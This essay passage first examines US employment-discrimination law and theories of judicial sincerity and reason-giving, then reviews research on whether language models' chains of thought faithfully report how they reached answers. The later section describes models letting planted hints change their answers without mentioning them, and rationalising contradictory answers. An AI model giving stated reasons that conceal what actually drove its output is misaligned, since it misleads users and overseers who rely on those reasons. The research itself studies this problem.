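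Sommers and Norton (2007) tested a legal procedure that resembles the second step of *McDonnell Douglas*. Lawyers in American trials may usually reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but they may not do so because of race. If the opposing lawyer objects, they must give a race-neutral explanation. In the study, college students, law students and practising lawyers played the prosecutor of a Black defendant and had to reject one of two jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was sceptical of statistical evidence. Participants rejected the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and the other juror was white, and 53% of the time when their races were reversed. Race decided the choice for at least 24% of participants, but few mentioned race. They usually cited the journalist's articles or the other juror's doubts about statistics.

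The participants had little at stake, and most were students, so these figures can't show how often employers do the same thing. But they do show why producing a lawful reason is a weak test. The journalist had in fact written the articles, and the male candidate did have more experience, so checking those facts would not help an opponent. A court looking at one choice would also have trouble finding a comparator, because the bias lay in how much weight the participants gave each quality. The court would do better to compare the weights across many decisions, or with criteria the employer wrote down in advance. Uhlmann and Cohen's result suggests that writing criteria down in advance may also prevent some of the discrimination.

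### Two motives for one decision

Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in 1982. Partners praised her for helping to win a large government contract, but many of them and some of her staff found her abrasive. Other complaints were about her being a woman. One partner called her "macho", another recommended "a course at charm school", and a third advised her to dress, walk and talk more femininely. The firm put her candidacy on hold and later declined to propose her again. It seems to have acted on both a permitted reason, her abrasiveness, and a forbidden one, her sex.

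In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court held that when an employee proves that sex played a part in a decision, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. Justice Brennan, writing for four justices, compared a discriminatory and a legitimate motive to two forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone, and thought it would be strange to say that neither had caused the movement. He considered sex a motive if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of decision and answering truthfully, would have included the fact that the candidate was a woman. This definition works for the partner who recommended charm school for Hopkins, but less well for people who would sincerely have left sex out of their answer.

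Under *Price Waterhouse*, an employer won if it proved that it would have made the same decision anyway. Congress changed this in 1991. An employer now violates Title VII if race, sex or another listed characteristic was a *motivating factor*, "even though other factors also motivated the practice". If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the employee can still get a ruling in her favour, some court orders and her legal fees, but not damages or the job. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), a casino had dismissed a woman after a fight with a male colleague, whom it suspended for five days. The Court held that she could use the motivating-factor rule without direct evidence such as a sexist remark.

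Other claims have a stricter test. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Court required employees alleging age discrimination to prove *but-for causation*, which means the employer would not have acted as it did but for their age. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), it applied the same test to retaliation under Title VII. Justice Kennedy worried that, under a looser test, an employee who expected to be fired for poor work might make an unfounded complaint of discrimination and then call the dismissal retaliation.

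Suppose a warehouse manager dismisses a 58-year-old woman who is often late and has complained about discrimination. The jury is sure that he dismissed her partly for her lateness and partly for one forbidden reason, which could be her age, her sex or her complaint. The outcome depends on which of these it was and on whether the jury thinks he would have dismissed her without it.

| Forbidden consideration and rule | He would have dismissed her anyway | He would have kept her | The jury cannot tell |
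|---|---|---|---|
| Her sex, under *Price Waterhouse* | Employer wins | She wins | She wins |
| Her sex, under the 1991 Act | She wins, without damages or her job | She wins | She wins |
| Her age (*Gross*) or her complaint (*Nassar*) | Employer wins | Employee wins | Employer wins |

The right-hand column may matter most in practice. If each motive might have been enough on its own, there is often no evidence of what the manager would have done without one of them, so the side with the burden of proof will probably lose.

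The but-for test is less harsh than people sometimes assume, because an event can have more than one but-for cause, and often does, as the Supreme Court noted in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Suppose a manager dislikes older workers but dismisses them only when they give him an excuse, and he dismisses one who was late. Her age and her lateness are both but-for causes, so she wins. She loses only if he would have dismissed her for lateness whatever her age.

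Whether she should lose then depends on what the law is for. If the aim is to put her where a fair employer would have left her, she has no claim to damages, because a fair employer with the same standards would also have dismissed her. But if it is wrong to count someone's age against her at all, the manager did wrong, whatever his other reasons were. The 1991 Act separates these questions fairly neatly by making the motive a violation and considering the difference it made when deciding compensation. Apart from the wording of the statutes, there seems to be little reason to treat age discrimination differently.

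### Whether to abandon the framework

The last step of *McDonnell Douglas* suits an employee who says the stated reason was a cover for something else, but not the woman in the warehouse, whose manager gave one of his real reasons and left out another. This is one of several reasons some judges now want to abandon the framework.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, criticized the *McDonnell Douglas* framework in March 2025, when he dissented from the Supreme Court's decision not to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*. A Californian fire chief said that the city had dismissed him for attending a Christian leadership conference, while the city cited other misconduct as well. Thomas wrote that the framework had caused "widespread confusion", and he repeated the criticism in June in a concurrence to *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Servs.* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that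 her employer had passed her over for a lesbian and given her old job to a gay man. Some appeals courts had required members of majority groups to provide additional evidence at the framework's first step. The justices unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects everyone in the same terms, but they did not decide whether to keep the framework.

Much of the argument is about *summary judgment*, in which a judge ends a case before trial because the important facts are not really in dispute. Judge James Ho, joined by Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod, set out the objections in a concurrence in the Fifth Circuit's *Holloway* ruling. At this stage an employee should only have to show that a jury could reasonably find for him, but the framework, taken literally, makes him prove the first step on the balance of probabilities. It also makes him prove that the employer's reason was not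 the true one, although under the 1991 Act he could win at trial even if he accepted that it was one of the true reasons. The panel still applied the framework because the court's own precedents required it.

The Eleventh Circuit found a way around these problems in *Smith v. Lockheed-Martin Corp.* (2011). Lockheed had dismissed a white supervisor for forwarding a racist joke, but had only suspended Black employees who sent jokes about white people. Those employees were poor comparators because they were not supervisors, but the company had also been tracking discipline by race and had reason to fear bad publicity about racism. The court let the case go to a jury because the evidence as a whole could form a "convincing mosaic" of discrimination. It reaffirmed this approach in December 2025 in *Ismael v. Roundtree*, a retaliation case brought by a sheriff's office employee in Georgia. As Mondaq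 reports, the court still presumes discrimination if the employee makes a prima facie case and the employer stays silent. Once the employer gives a reason, the judge must consider all the evidence and can't end the case merely because the employee hasn't disproved that reason.

This is closer to how evidence works. In the earlier arithmetic, proof that the employer's stated reason was false changed the probability of discrimination, but other facts could change it just as much. A judge who stops when the employee fails to prove pretext may never consider a manager's insulting remarks or how he treated other staff.

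The framework also has advantages. It gives employees a presumption of discrimination when they have no direct evidence, and it makes the employer commit to a specific reason that they can investigate. More than 57,000 opinions have cited it, so judges and lawyers know it well, and a looser standard might lead two judges to opposite conclusions about the same evidence. It also lets employers dispose of weak claims without paying for a trial. Holloway would probably have lost under any standard, because he accused the company of treating colleagues of other races better but admitted that all his evidence was based on how he and other people felt.

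Most commentators expect employees to gain if courts abandon the *McDonnell Douglas* framework. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that removing the rules judges have added to the statute would help employees more often than employers. The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* warns companies that winning before trial would become harder. The Eleventh Circuit's approach seems the best available option because it still pushes employers to give a reason, but the case doesn't depend entirely on whether the employee can disprove that reason.

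The Supreme Court has so far declined to choose between the approaches. In January 2026 it turned down a request to overrule the framework in a case brought by a former medical school dean, National Law Review reported. On 5 October it turned down two more petitions (National Law Review, 2026). One asked whether an employee must disprove the employer's stated reason, and the other asked whether the employee must prove pretext to reach a trial. For now, the answer depends partly on where the employee works. Bravo lost in Texas because he had no comparator, but if he had taught in Georgia, a judge would at least have considered the rest of his evidence.

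## Which kind of reason the affected person is owed

An American employee can win a discrimination case by proving that her employer's motive was discriminatory, while someone who challenges a government agency usually has to show that the agency's argument was bad. The better approach depends on what the reasons are for. Writers say that giving reasons helps correct errors, guides people's future conduct, shows respect for the person affected, makes public power legitimate and deters abuse. A justifying reason serves some of these purposes well but barely serves others.

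Two cases help show the difference. In the first, the missing report justified the licensing chair's refusal, but he made it to punish a critic. In the second, a judge hears a tenancy dispute that the law leaves open. She tosses a coin, it favours the landlord, and she writes an opinion for him that no lawyer can fault. She believes every argument in it. The chair had a bad operative reason, while the judge had no operative reason for preferring the landlord to the tenant.

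### What each purpose requires

A justifying reason is usually enough for correcting errors. An applicant who learns that the board refused her over a missing report can reply that she filed it a month ago, and an appeal court can check the judge's opinion without knowing about the coin. Schwartzman (2008) adds in *Judicial Sincerity* that published reasons may prompt others to supply facts the judge lacked. But this works only for mistakes in the stated reason. If the chair has confused the applicant with another woman of the same name, she could easily correct him if she knew what he thinks she did, but he hasn't told her.

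Stated reasons can guide people's conduct if officials follow them next time. Krotoszynski (2022), in *On the Importance of Being Earnest*, argues that federal judges adhere to some constitutional doctrines far more reliably than to others, and that doctrines built on sincere reasons do constrain them. The licence applicant gains little from learning the rule about safety reports if the chair will cite something else next year. In the coin case, however, the justification is a better guide than the actual cause of the decision, because landlords and tenants can plan around a published opinion that later judges follow but would learn nothing useful from a report that the coin came up heads.

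Giving reasons is also a way for officials to respect the people over whom they have power. Schwartzman quotes Ruth Bader Ginsburg's account of an appeal court that promised an immediate decision to any parties willing to go without an opinion. In her nearly five years there, nobody accepted. She thought that the parties, especially the losers, wanted to know why the court ruled as it did. An argument they can assess gives them part of what they want. But they also presented their own arguments expecting the judge to weigh them, and a judge who decides by flipping a coin does not do so. If they had wanted a random result, they could have arranged one without her. Telling them about the coin afterwards would be honest, but it would not make up for her failure to weigh their arguments.

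The affected person may therefore have a claim to a decision made on acceptable grounds, and a separate claim to a truthful report of the actual grounds. If the chair wrote truthfully that he was refusing the applicant because of her article, he would still have wronged her by deciding on that basis. The truthful report is valuable to her mainly because it lets her discover that wrong.

Public legitimacy, as Schwartzman uses the term, requires officials to be able to justify coercion to the people who face it, which is different from having the public's support. Good arguments may not be enough for this, because Kant's test of public right depends on the principle a person acts on. Kant thought an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Schwartzman's example is a judge who decides that criminal defendants always lose, and who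 could not go on doing so once people knew. The board could publish a rule of refusing incomplete applications, so the chair's notice passes the test, but the chair fails it because he acted on a rule of refusing the board's critics, which the board could not publish.

The judge who secretly tosses a coin is a harder case, because a court might openly announce that it settles evenly balanced disputes by lot, and that wouldn't obviously be illegitimate. Her secrecy is more suspect than her method. Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, according to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, and the parties can't challenge a coin toss they don't know about.

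Deterring abuse requires attention to operative reasons, the ones that actually moved the decision-maker. If the chair only has to justify his decisions, then whenever a file has a gap he can cite it to hide his real motive. Ordering him to state that motive won't help much, since an official who abuses his power will probably also lie about it. The judge who decides by coin toss poses less risk of abuse than one who deliberates, because a fair coin can't be biased towards landlords.

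### The case that justification is enough

Public reason theories, of which John Rawls's is the best known, hold that political power is legitimate only if officials can justify it with reasons that the people subject to it could accept. On a simple version of this view, the licence applicant can ask whether the refusal was justifiable to her, and the chair's private thoughts are irrelevant.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a more general argument in *Self-Defense* (1991). She imagined a wartime pilot who has orders to bomb a town containing a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks whether he may do it. She argued that he needs to know how much the factory matters and what would happen to the children, and that it would be absurd to tell him the answer depends on what he would be intending. T. M. Scanlon took a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he wrote that people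 often confuse whether someone may do a thing with how well he decided to do it. Fallon's *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017) cites Scanlon's book for the distinction between a person's motives and the considerations that make an action permissible.

On this argument, the board's chair should ask whether he may refuse this file, and the answer depends on the rules, the missing report and how the board treats other incomplete files. It doesn't depend on his feelings about the article, which he can't change at will anyway. His spite may be a reason to replace him, but it doesn't make a permissible refusal impermissible.

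This also shows that the licence refusal tests more than the chair's motive. He writes to other people who forget the report, so the applicant can complain of unequal treatment without mentioning his motive. To isolate the motive, suppose instead that he refuses every incomplete file, but refused hers because of her article, before he noticed that the report was missing. An honest chair would have refused her too. By Thomson's reasoning, she can think badly of him but has no complaint about the refusal.

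### Why motive still matters

Scanlon thought motive affected the *meaning* of an action, its significance for the people involved given the reasons behind it. A refusal that punishes criticism is a reprisal, and other critics who hear about it have reason to keep quiet. If the applicant discovers the chair's motive, she can reasonably deal with the board differently, even though an honest chair would have sent her the same letter.

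Scanlon also accepted that intention can affect permissibility indirectly, when it indicates what someone will do next. An honest chair will grant the applicant a licence once she encloses the report, but this one may search her files for another reason to refuse.

Motive also affects whether an official treats like cases alike. If the chair acts on criticism, two applicants with identical files can get different answers because one wrote to a newspaper. A judge who decides by coin can treat like cases differently for no reason. Two identical disputes have an even chance of ending in opposite results, and ten have only about one chance in 500 of all ending the same way. The judge could avoid this by following her own published reasons after the first case, but then she could use the coin only once for each legal question.

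Someone who agrees with Thomson could accept much of this and reply that the chair's motive is only evidence of what makes the refusal wrong, which is the unequal treatment or the later refusals. This reply works fairly well for private choices but less well for officials. The public lends the chair the power to keep someone out of her trade for limited purposes, and he exceeds them when he uses it to settle a score, whether or not the file has a gap. Thomson's pilot also acts under authority, but the children's claim not to be killed doesn't depend on the terms of that authority, whereas the applicant's complaint is that the chair violated the terms of his.

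The same argument applies to the coin judge, but how strongly depends on whether she read the briefs before tossing the coin. She did most of what the public appointed her to do if she tossed it only after reading them and finding them evenly balanced, but not if she tossed it without reading them, even if her opinion would have been identical.

### Sincerity without psychology

Schwartzman and Fallon both argue that judges owe more than a sound argument but less than an account of their psychology. Under Schwartzman's principle, a judge must tell the people governed by a decision at least one reason that she believes is sufficient to justify it, and she must offer as justification only reasons that she believes are sufficient. She does not have to give the reason she likes best. Suppose one of three judges would prefer to decide a case on a broad ground, but his colleagues accept only a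 narrow one, which he also thinks is sufficient. Schwartzman thinks he can write the opinion on the narrow ground, never mention the broad one, and still do everything he owes the parties.

Golding objected that a judge's sincerity is irrelevant to whether her decision is justifiable. Schwartzman concedes that an insincere judge can give a sound argument and a sincere one a bad argument. But he replies that a judge can't check which arguments are sound independently of her own beliefs, so she is more likely to give a sound one if she gives one she believes. This is probably true of most judges, although good advocates often argue well for positions they reject. He also replies that if judges publish arguments they don't believe, nobody can criticise the ones they do believe.

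Fallon distinguishes the obligations of candour, which no decent judge should breach, from an ideal that even very good judges often miss. The obligations require judges to make only arguments they believe are valid, not to knowingly mislead their readers, and to try conscientiously to explain how they could consider their reasons adequate. Disclosing the moral or policy judgment that was actually decisive is normally only part of the ideal, though Fallon says he was once inclined to treat failing to disclose it as a breach of duty.

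Fallon mentions several considerations against a stricter duty, including that a judge could always give deeper reasons, that experienced judges may decide better than they can explain, and that judges sometimes compromise. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Justice Brennan wanted courts to apply their strictest test to laws that treat men and women differently, but he settled for an intermediate test to win two colleagues' votes. That test has lasted, and Fallon thinks a duty to describe such bargains could do more harm than good.

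Schwartzman is stricter than Fallon about joint opinions. He thinks a judge who considers one of an opinion's two arguments incorrect must get it removed or write separately. Fallon would let a judge who is holding a majority together include arguments that her colleagues endorse but she finds too weak to stand alone, as long as the opinion also contains arguments she considers sufficient.

An official who gives a sincere justification believes it, but that belief may not have influenced the decision. A judge can meet all of Schwartzman's conditions without having acted on the reasons she gives, although he sometimes writes as though sincere reasons were the actual grounds of a decision.

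| Case | Does a sufficient reason exist? | Is the official sincere? | Does the official avoid misleading readers? | Is the operative reason public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge publishes a sound argument that she thinks is wrong | Yes | No | No | No |
| The coin judge | Yes | Yes | Debatable | She had none for choosing the landlord |
| The licensing chair | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A judge leaves out the broader ground he prefers | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps only in part |
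| A judge disbelieves a witness because of his accent, without realising it | Unclear | Yes | Not knowingly | Yes, but not what caused it |

Fallon's rule against misleading people covers the chair's conduct better than a requirement of sincerity does. Schwartzman retells a story about St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied "Not far away" and rowed past them. He said only what he believed, and so did the chair, but she knew the applicant would take the missing report to be the reason for the refusal. The coin judge misleads readers if she knows they will assume that the argument in her opinion led her to the result, but not if they read it only as an argument for the result. A rule against knowingly misleading readers can't help, though, when officials are sincerely wrong about their own motives, as people often are.

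### When an official may give an insincere reason

In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, Mathilde Cohen (2010) asks when legal decision-makers may lie. One suggested answer is that they may lie to avoid openly choosing between values that society can't bear to rank. In a talk on judicial sincerity, Schwartzman describes Guido Calabresi's reading of *Bakke*, the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on race in university admissions. Calabresi thought the case set equality of opportunity against correcting past racial injustice, and that the Court avoided the choice through a "legal subterfuge".

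Others defend insincerity as a way to preserve public confidence in the courts, for example by letting judges appear unanimous. Schwartzman considers this speculative. The US Supreme Court was unanimous when it ordered the desegregation of schools, and much of the South resisted anyway. In 2000 it split bitterly over a presidential election but kept its public support. These examples suggest that courts can survive open disagreement, but they are weaker evidence of how people would react if judges admitted to unpopular motives.

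Schwartzman allows an exception where the law is deeply immoral. A judge facing a law that upholds slavery could apply it, reject it openly, resign, or free someone by pretending that the law required it. In the last case, the slaveholder would receive a false justification, but it is hard to believe that he had much claim to a true one. Schwartzman expects such cases to be rare in constitutional democracies.

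Judges can often also stay silent. Fallon, citing Mathilde Cohen's later work, says that American federal courts have no general duty to give reasons. A court that issues a bare ruling leaves people uninformed but doesn't deceive them. Silence may have its own drawback, however. In another article, *The Rule of Law as the Rule of Reasons* (2010), Cohen argues that lawyers have come to regard the rule of law as inseparable from giving reasons that justify decisions, and asks whether the two are necessarily connected.

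The purposes of reason-giving suggest roughly how much insincerity is acceptable. An insincere reason does the least harm when people need only a rule to follow and officials will stick to that rule, and the most harm when the person affected is relying on the reason to find out whether an official has abused his power.

### The right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model to identify poorly performing teachers, and dismissed some of them partly because of its results. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, who taught maths, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) uses the case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions that they can't reasonably avoid, whether or not those institutions use computers. Vredenburgh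 bases this right on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and hold officials to account for mistakes.

Vredenburgh distinguishes intentional, causal and normative explanations, which correspond closely to operative reasons, causal explanations and justifying reasons. She defends a right to causal and normative explanations based on the institution's rules. A dismissed teacher could presumably learn how the rules led to her dismissal and what is supposed to justify them, but she would have no right to hear what motivated a particular official.

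This omission is surprising, since Vredenburgh says that people need protection from officials who decide for the wrong reasons. But someone preparing her next application or appealing against a mistake can often manage with the rule and its justification. Vredenburgh also wants free experts to provide causal explanations for whole populations. If they found that the board refuses critics who forget the report and writes polite letters to everyone else, they would expose the chair without asking him anything. But they would need to compare several critics, and he may have had only one.

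Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, objects that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. That could reveal a bias against critics about as well as Vredenburgh's experts could. But an applicant who learned only that the board's decisions were fair overall would not know what to change in her next application, or whether the board had mistaken her for someone else.

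## Whether AI systems' stated reasons report how they decided

The program that scored Washington's teachers gave no reasons for its scores, but a language model can write reasons for any decision, and it often writes them before giving the decision. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm may write that it needs the third side, use Pythagoras's theorem to get 13 cm, then add the three lengths and answer 30 cm. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. Some models write one when the user tells them to think step by step, and developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones without being told.

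The steps a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, because the model generates text in small pieces and each new piece can depend on everything already written. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps as external memory, where a model can store an intermediate result such as 13 cm and use it later. But the fact that the steps come first doesn't prove that they produced the answer, just as a judicial opinion that gives its reasons before the ruling doesn't prove that the judge decided last.

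### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation. They also argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

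Oana-Maria Camburu's definition, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, adds that faithfulness has nothing to do with whether the explanation contains correct arguments for the answer. This is the difference between a causal explanation and a justifying reason. A chain of thought could contain an excellent argument for refusing a licence and have had no effect on the refusal. (For a model, an operative reason can only mean a consideration that in fact changed the output. Using the term this way does not assume that models have motives.)

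In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper first circulated in 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is odd, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly. If a model refuses a loan because the applicant has moved house twice, a faithful explanation has to include that poor reason.

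Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. Many researchers skip that question. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and it labeled 217 as relying on the text as a true account of the model's computation.

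### Hints that change the answer

The most common test is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study also did not mention position when explaining their choices.

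Later researchers turned this into a rate. Suppose a model answers 400 questions, then answers them again with an added sentence saying that a professor favours a different option. It switches to the professor's option on 80 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the professor's influence on 20 of them. Its faithfulness rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The other 320 questions don't count because the model had no such switch to explain. Some of the 80 switches may be due to chance. If eight of them would have happened without the added sentence, and the model's reasoning didn't mention the professor on those eight, the rate should be 20 out of 72, or 28%.

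Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint, including a suggested answer from someone else and an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a reliable sign of faithfulness.

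Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. These rates are uncertain because three methods of identifying acknowledgments gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who receives only the final answer, as an applicant receives only the letter, may therefore miss most of what the reasoning discloses.

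In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave questions containing hints to 11 models available in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%). When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. These results don't establish Mehta's interpretation that models see the hints and choose not to report them. The 20.7% covers every trial, including those in which the hint made no difference to the answer. Mehta also asked the follow-up question in the same conversation, so a model could answer it correctly from the text of the original question, without any information about what had produced its first answer.

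Mehta also tried two remedies. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but in a control experiment they then reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. Readers then can't tell which reports to believe, just as they can't tell which grounds an agency acted on when it lists every one it can think of.

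### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to questions without planted hints, since ordinary users don't plant them. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. A consistent model should answer yes to one and no to the other.

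When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In one of these answers, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those answers, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The second argument is weak, but a reader would need to see both to notice that the model had changed its standard.

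Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than the other, and if its errors fitted a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The share of such pairs ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short limit on its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks almost perfectly faithful on this test, but in Chen's test it did not mention three-quarters of the hints that changed its answers. The strict criteria miss occasional rationalisations, and a good model answers most of these questions correctly.

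A contradictory pair doesn't always involve rationalisation. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts. In that case the facts in each chain of thought could have produced its answer, even though the two chains conflict. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they found traces of the lean towards yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began.

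### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the later sentences made no difference, they called the reasoning *post hoc*, meaning the model had generated it after the conclusion was settled. They also inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the amount of post-hoc reasoning varied widely and that larger models' reasoning tended to be less faithful.

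Lanham and colleagues warned that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a judge might vote after reading the briefs, then write a true account of the arguments that persuaded her. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that post-hoc reasoning and unfaithful reasoning tend to occur on different questions. The cases where reasoning made no difference to the answer were mostly those where the model already leaned strongly one way, while unfaithfulness was more common where it leaned only weakly.

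In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks and edited the models' reasoning in two ways. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a misleading mistake, the results varied more. On a task about spotting anachronisms, more than half the answers changed for every model, although reasoning had done little for accuracy on that task. The models could manage without the reasoning but still followed it when it was altered. An edit can therefore show that reasoning could change an answer even when the original reasoning had not.

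### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Researchers can also study a model's *activations*, the large sets of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A simple statistical classifier called a *probe* can learn to predict something from these numbers. Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations just before it began reasoning. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models.

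| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, as one would expect if the model worked out more of those answers while writing.

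Predicting a model's answer doesn't prove that the model has already settled on it. A clerk who knows a judge well might predict her ruling from the file, but the judge might still change her mind if the argument failed. Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the model's activations in the direction that the probe associated with the opposite answer. This changed more answers than an equally large push in a random direction. In one case the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and used this to support its new answer. Like the split-brain patient with the shovel, it gave a reason for a response that something else had caused.

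But the researchers kept intervening on the network throughout the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the network's state beforehand was enough to determine the answer. The method changed few answers when they tried it on a reasoning model.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied a problem much like that of the two identical refusal notices. If a hint suggests option B and the model answers B, the hint may have changed the answer, or the model might have answered B without it. They asked each question with and without the hint to find out which had happened, and trained probes to recognise the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. They used only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint.

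Probes applied before any reasoning predicted these cases about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, identified them from the whole chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. A more capable reader might have matched the later probes, and the three models probed were small. Still, the activations contained evidence of the hint's influence that GPT-5 nano did not find in the text.

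### Whether an omission is a rationalisation

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A model's computation happens in many parts of the network at once, and a short narrative has to leave most of it out. Zaman and Srivastava applied other tests, including replacing the reasoning with dots, to responses that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. For some models, more than half of these responses passed at least one of the other tests.

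Zaman and Srivastava's most informative experiment separates two ways a hint can affect an answer. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% when it sees the plain question and its original reasoning. If adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30%, the hint has a *direct effect* of 20 percentage points. If leaving the hint out but substituting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability to 35%, the hint has an *indirect effect* of 25 points through the reasoning. When the hint was attributed to a professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in every combination of three small models and three tasks, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The effect was less consistent in larger models.

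This shows that some of the model's written reasoning helped produce its answer. But the professor's opinion also influenced the answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. The judge who disbelieved a witness because of his accent left out a cause in the same way. Someone trying to find out whether a licensing system penalises critics would need to know about the omitted cause.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention it was close to 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in formatting, extra attempts barely raised that chance. They think the model could often have mentioned the professor but left him out for brevity. But an applicant normally receives one explanation, and she can't tell whether it is the one that mentions the professor. Their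 automated judge was poor at recognising mentions of a hint, though the results held when they kept only responses that contained none of the hint's wording.

Wording can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making reasoning look more independent of an answer than it is. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model a question and its answer and had it write reasoning that led from one to the other. When they told it not to reveal the answer early, less of the answer's wording appeared in the reasoning, but the answer had more influence on which words the model wrote next.

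### Tasks that need written reasoning

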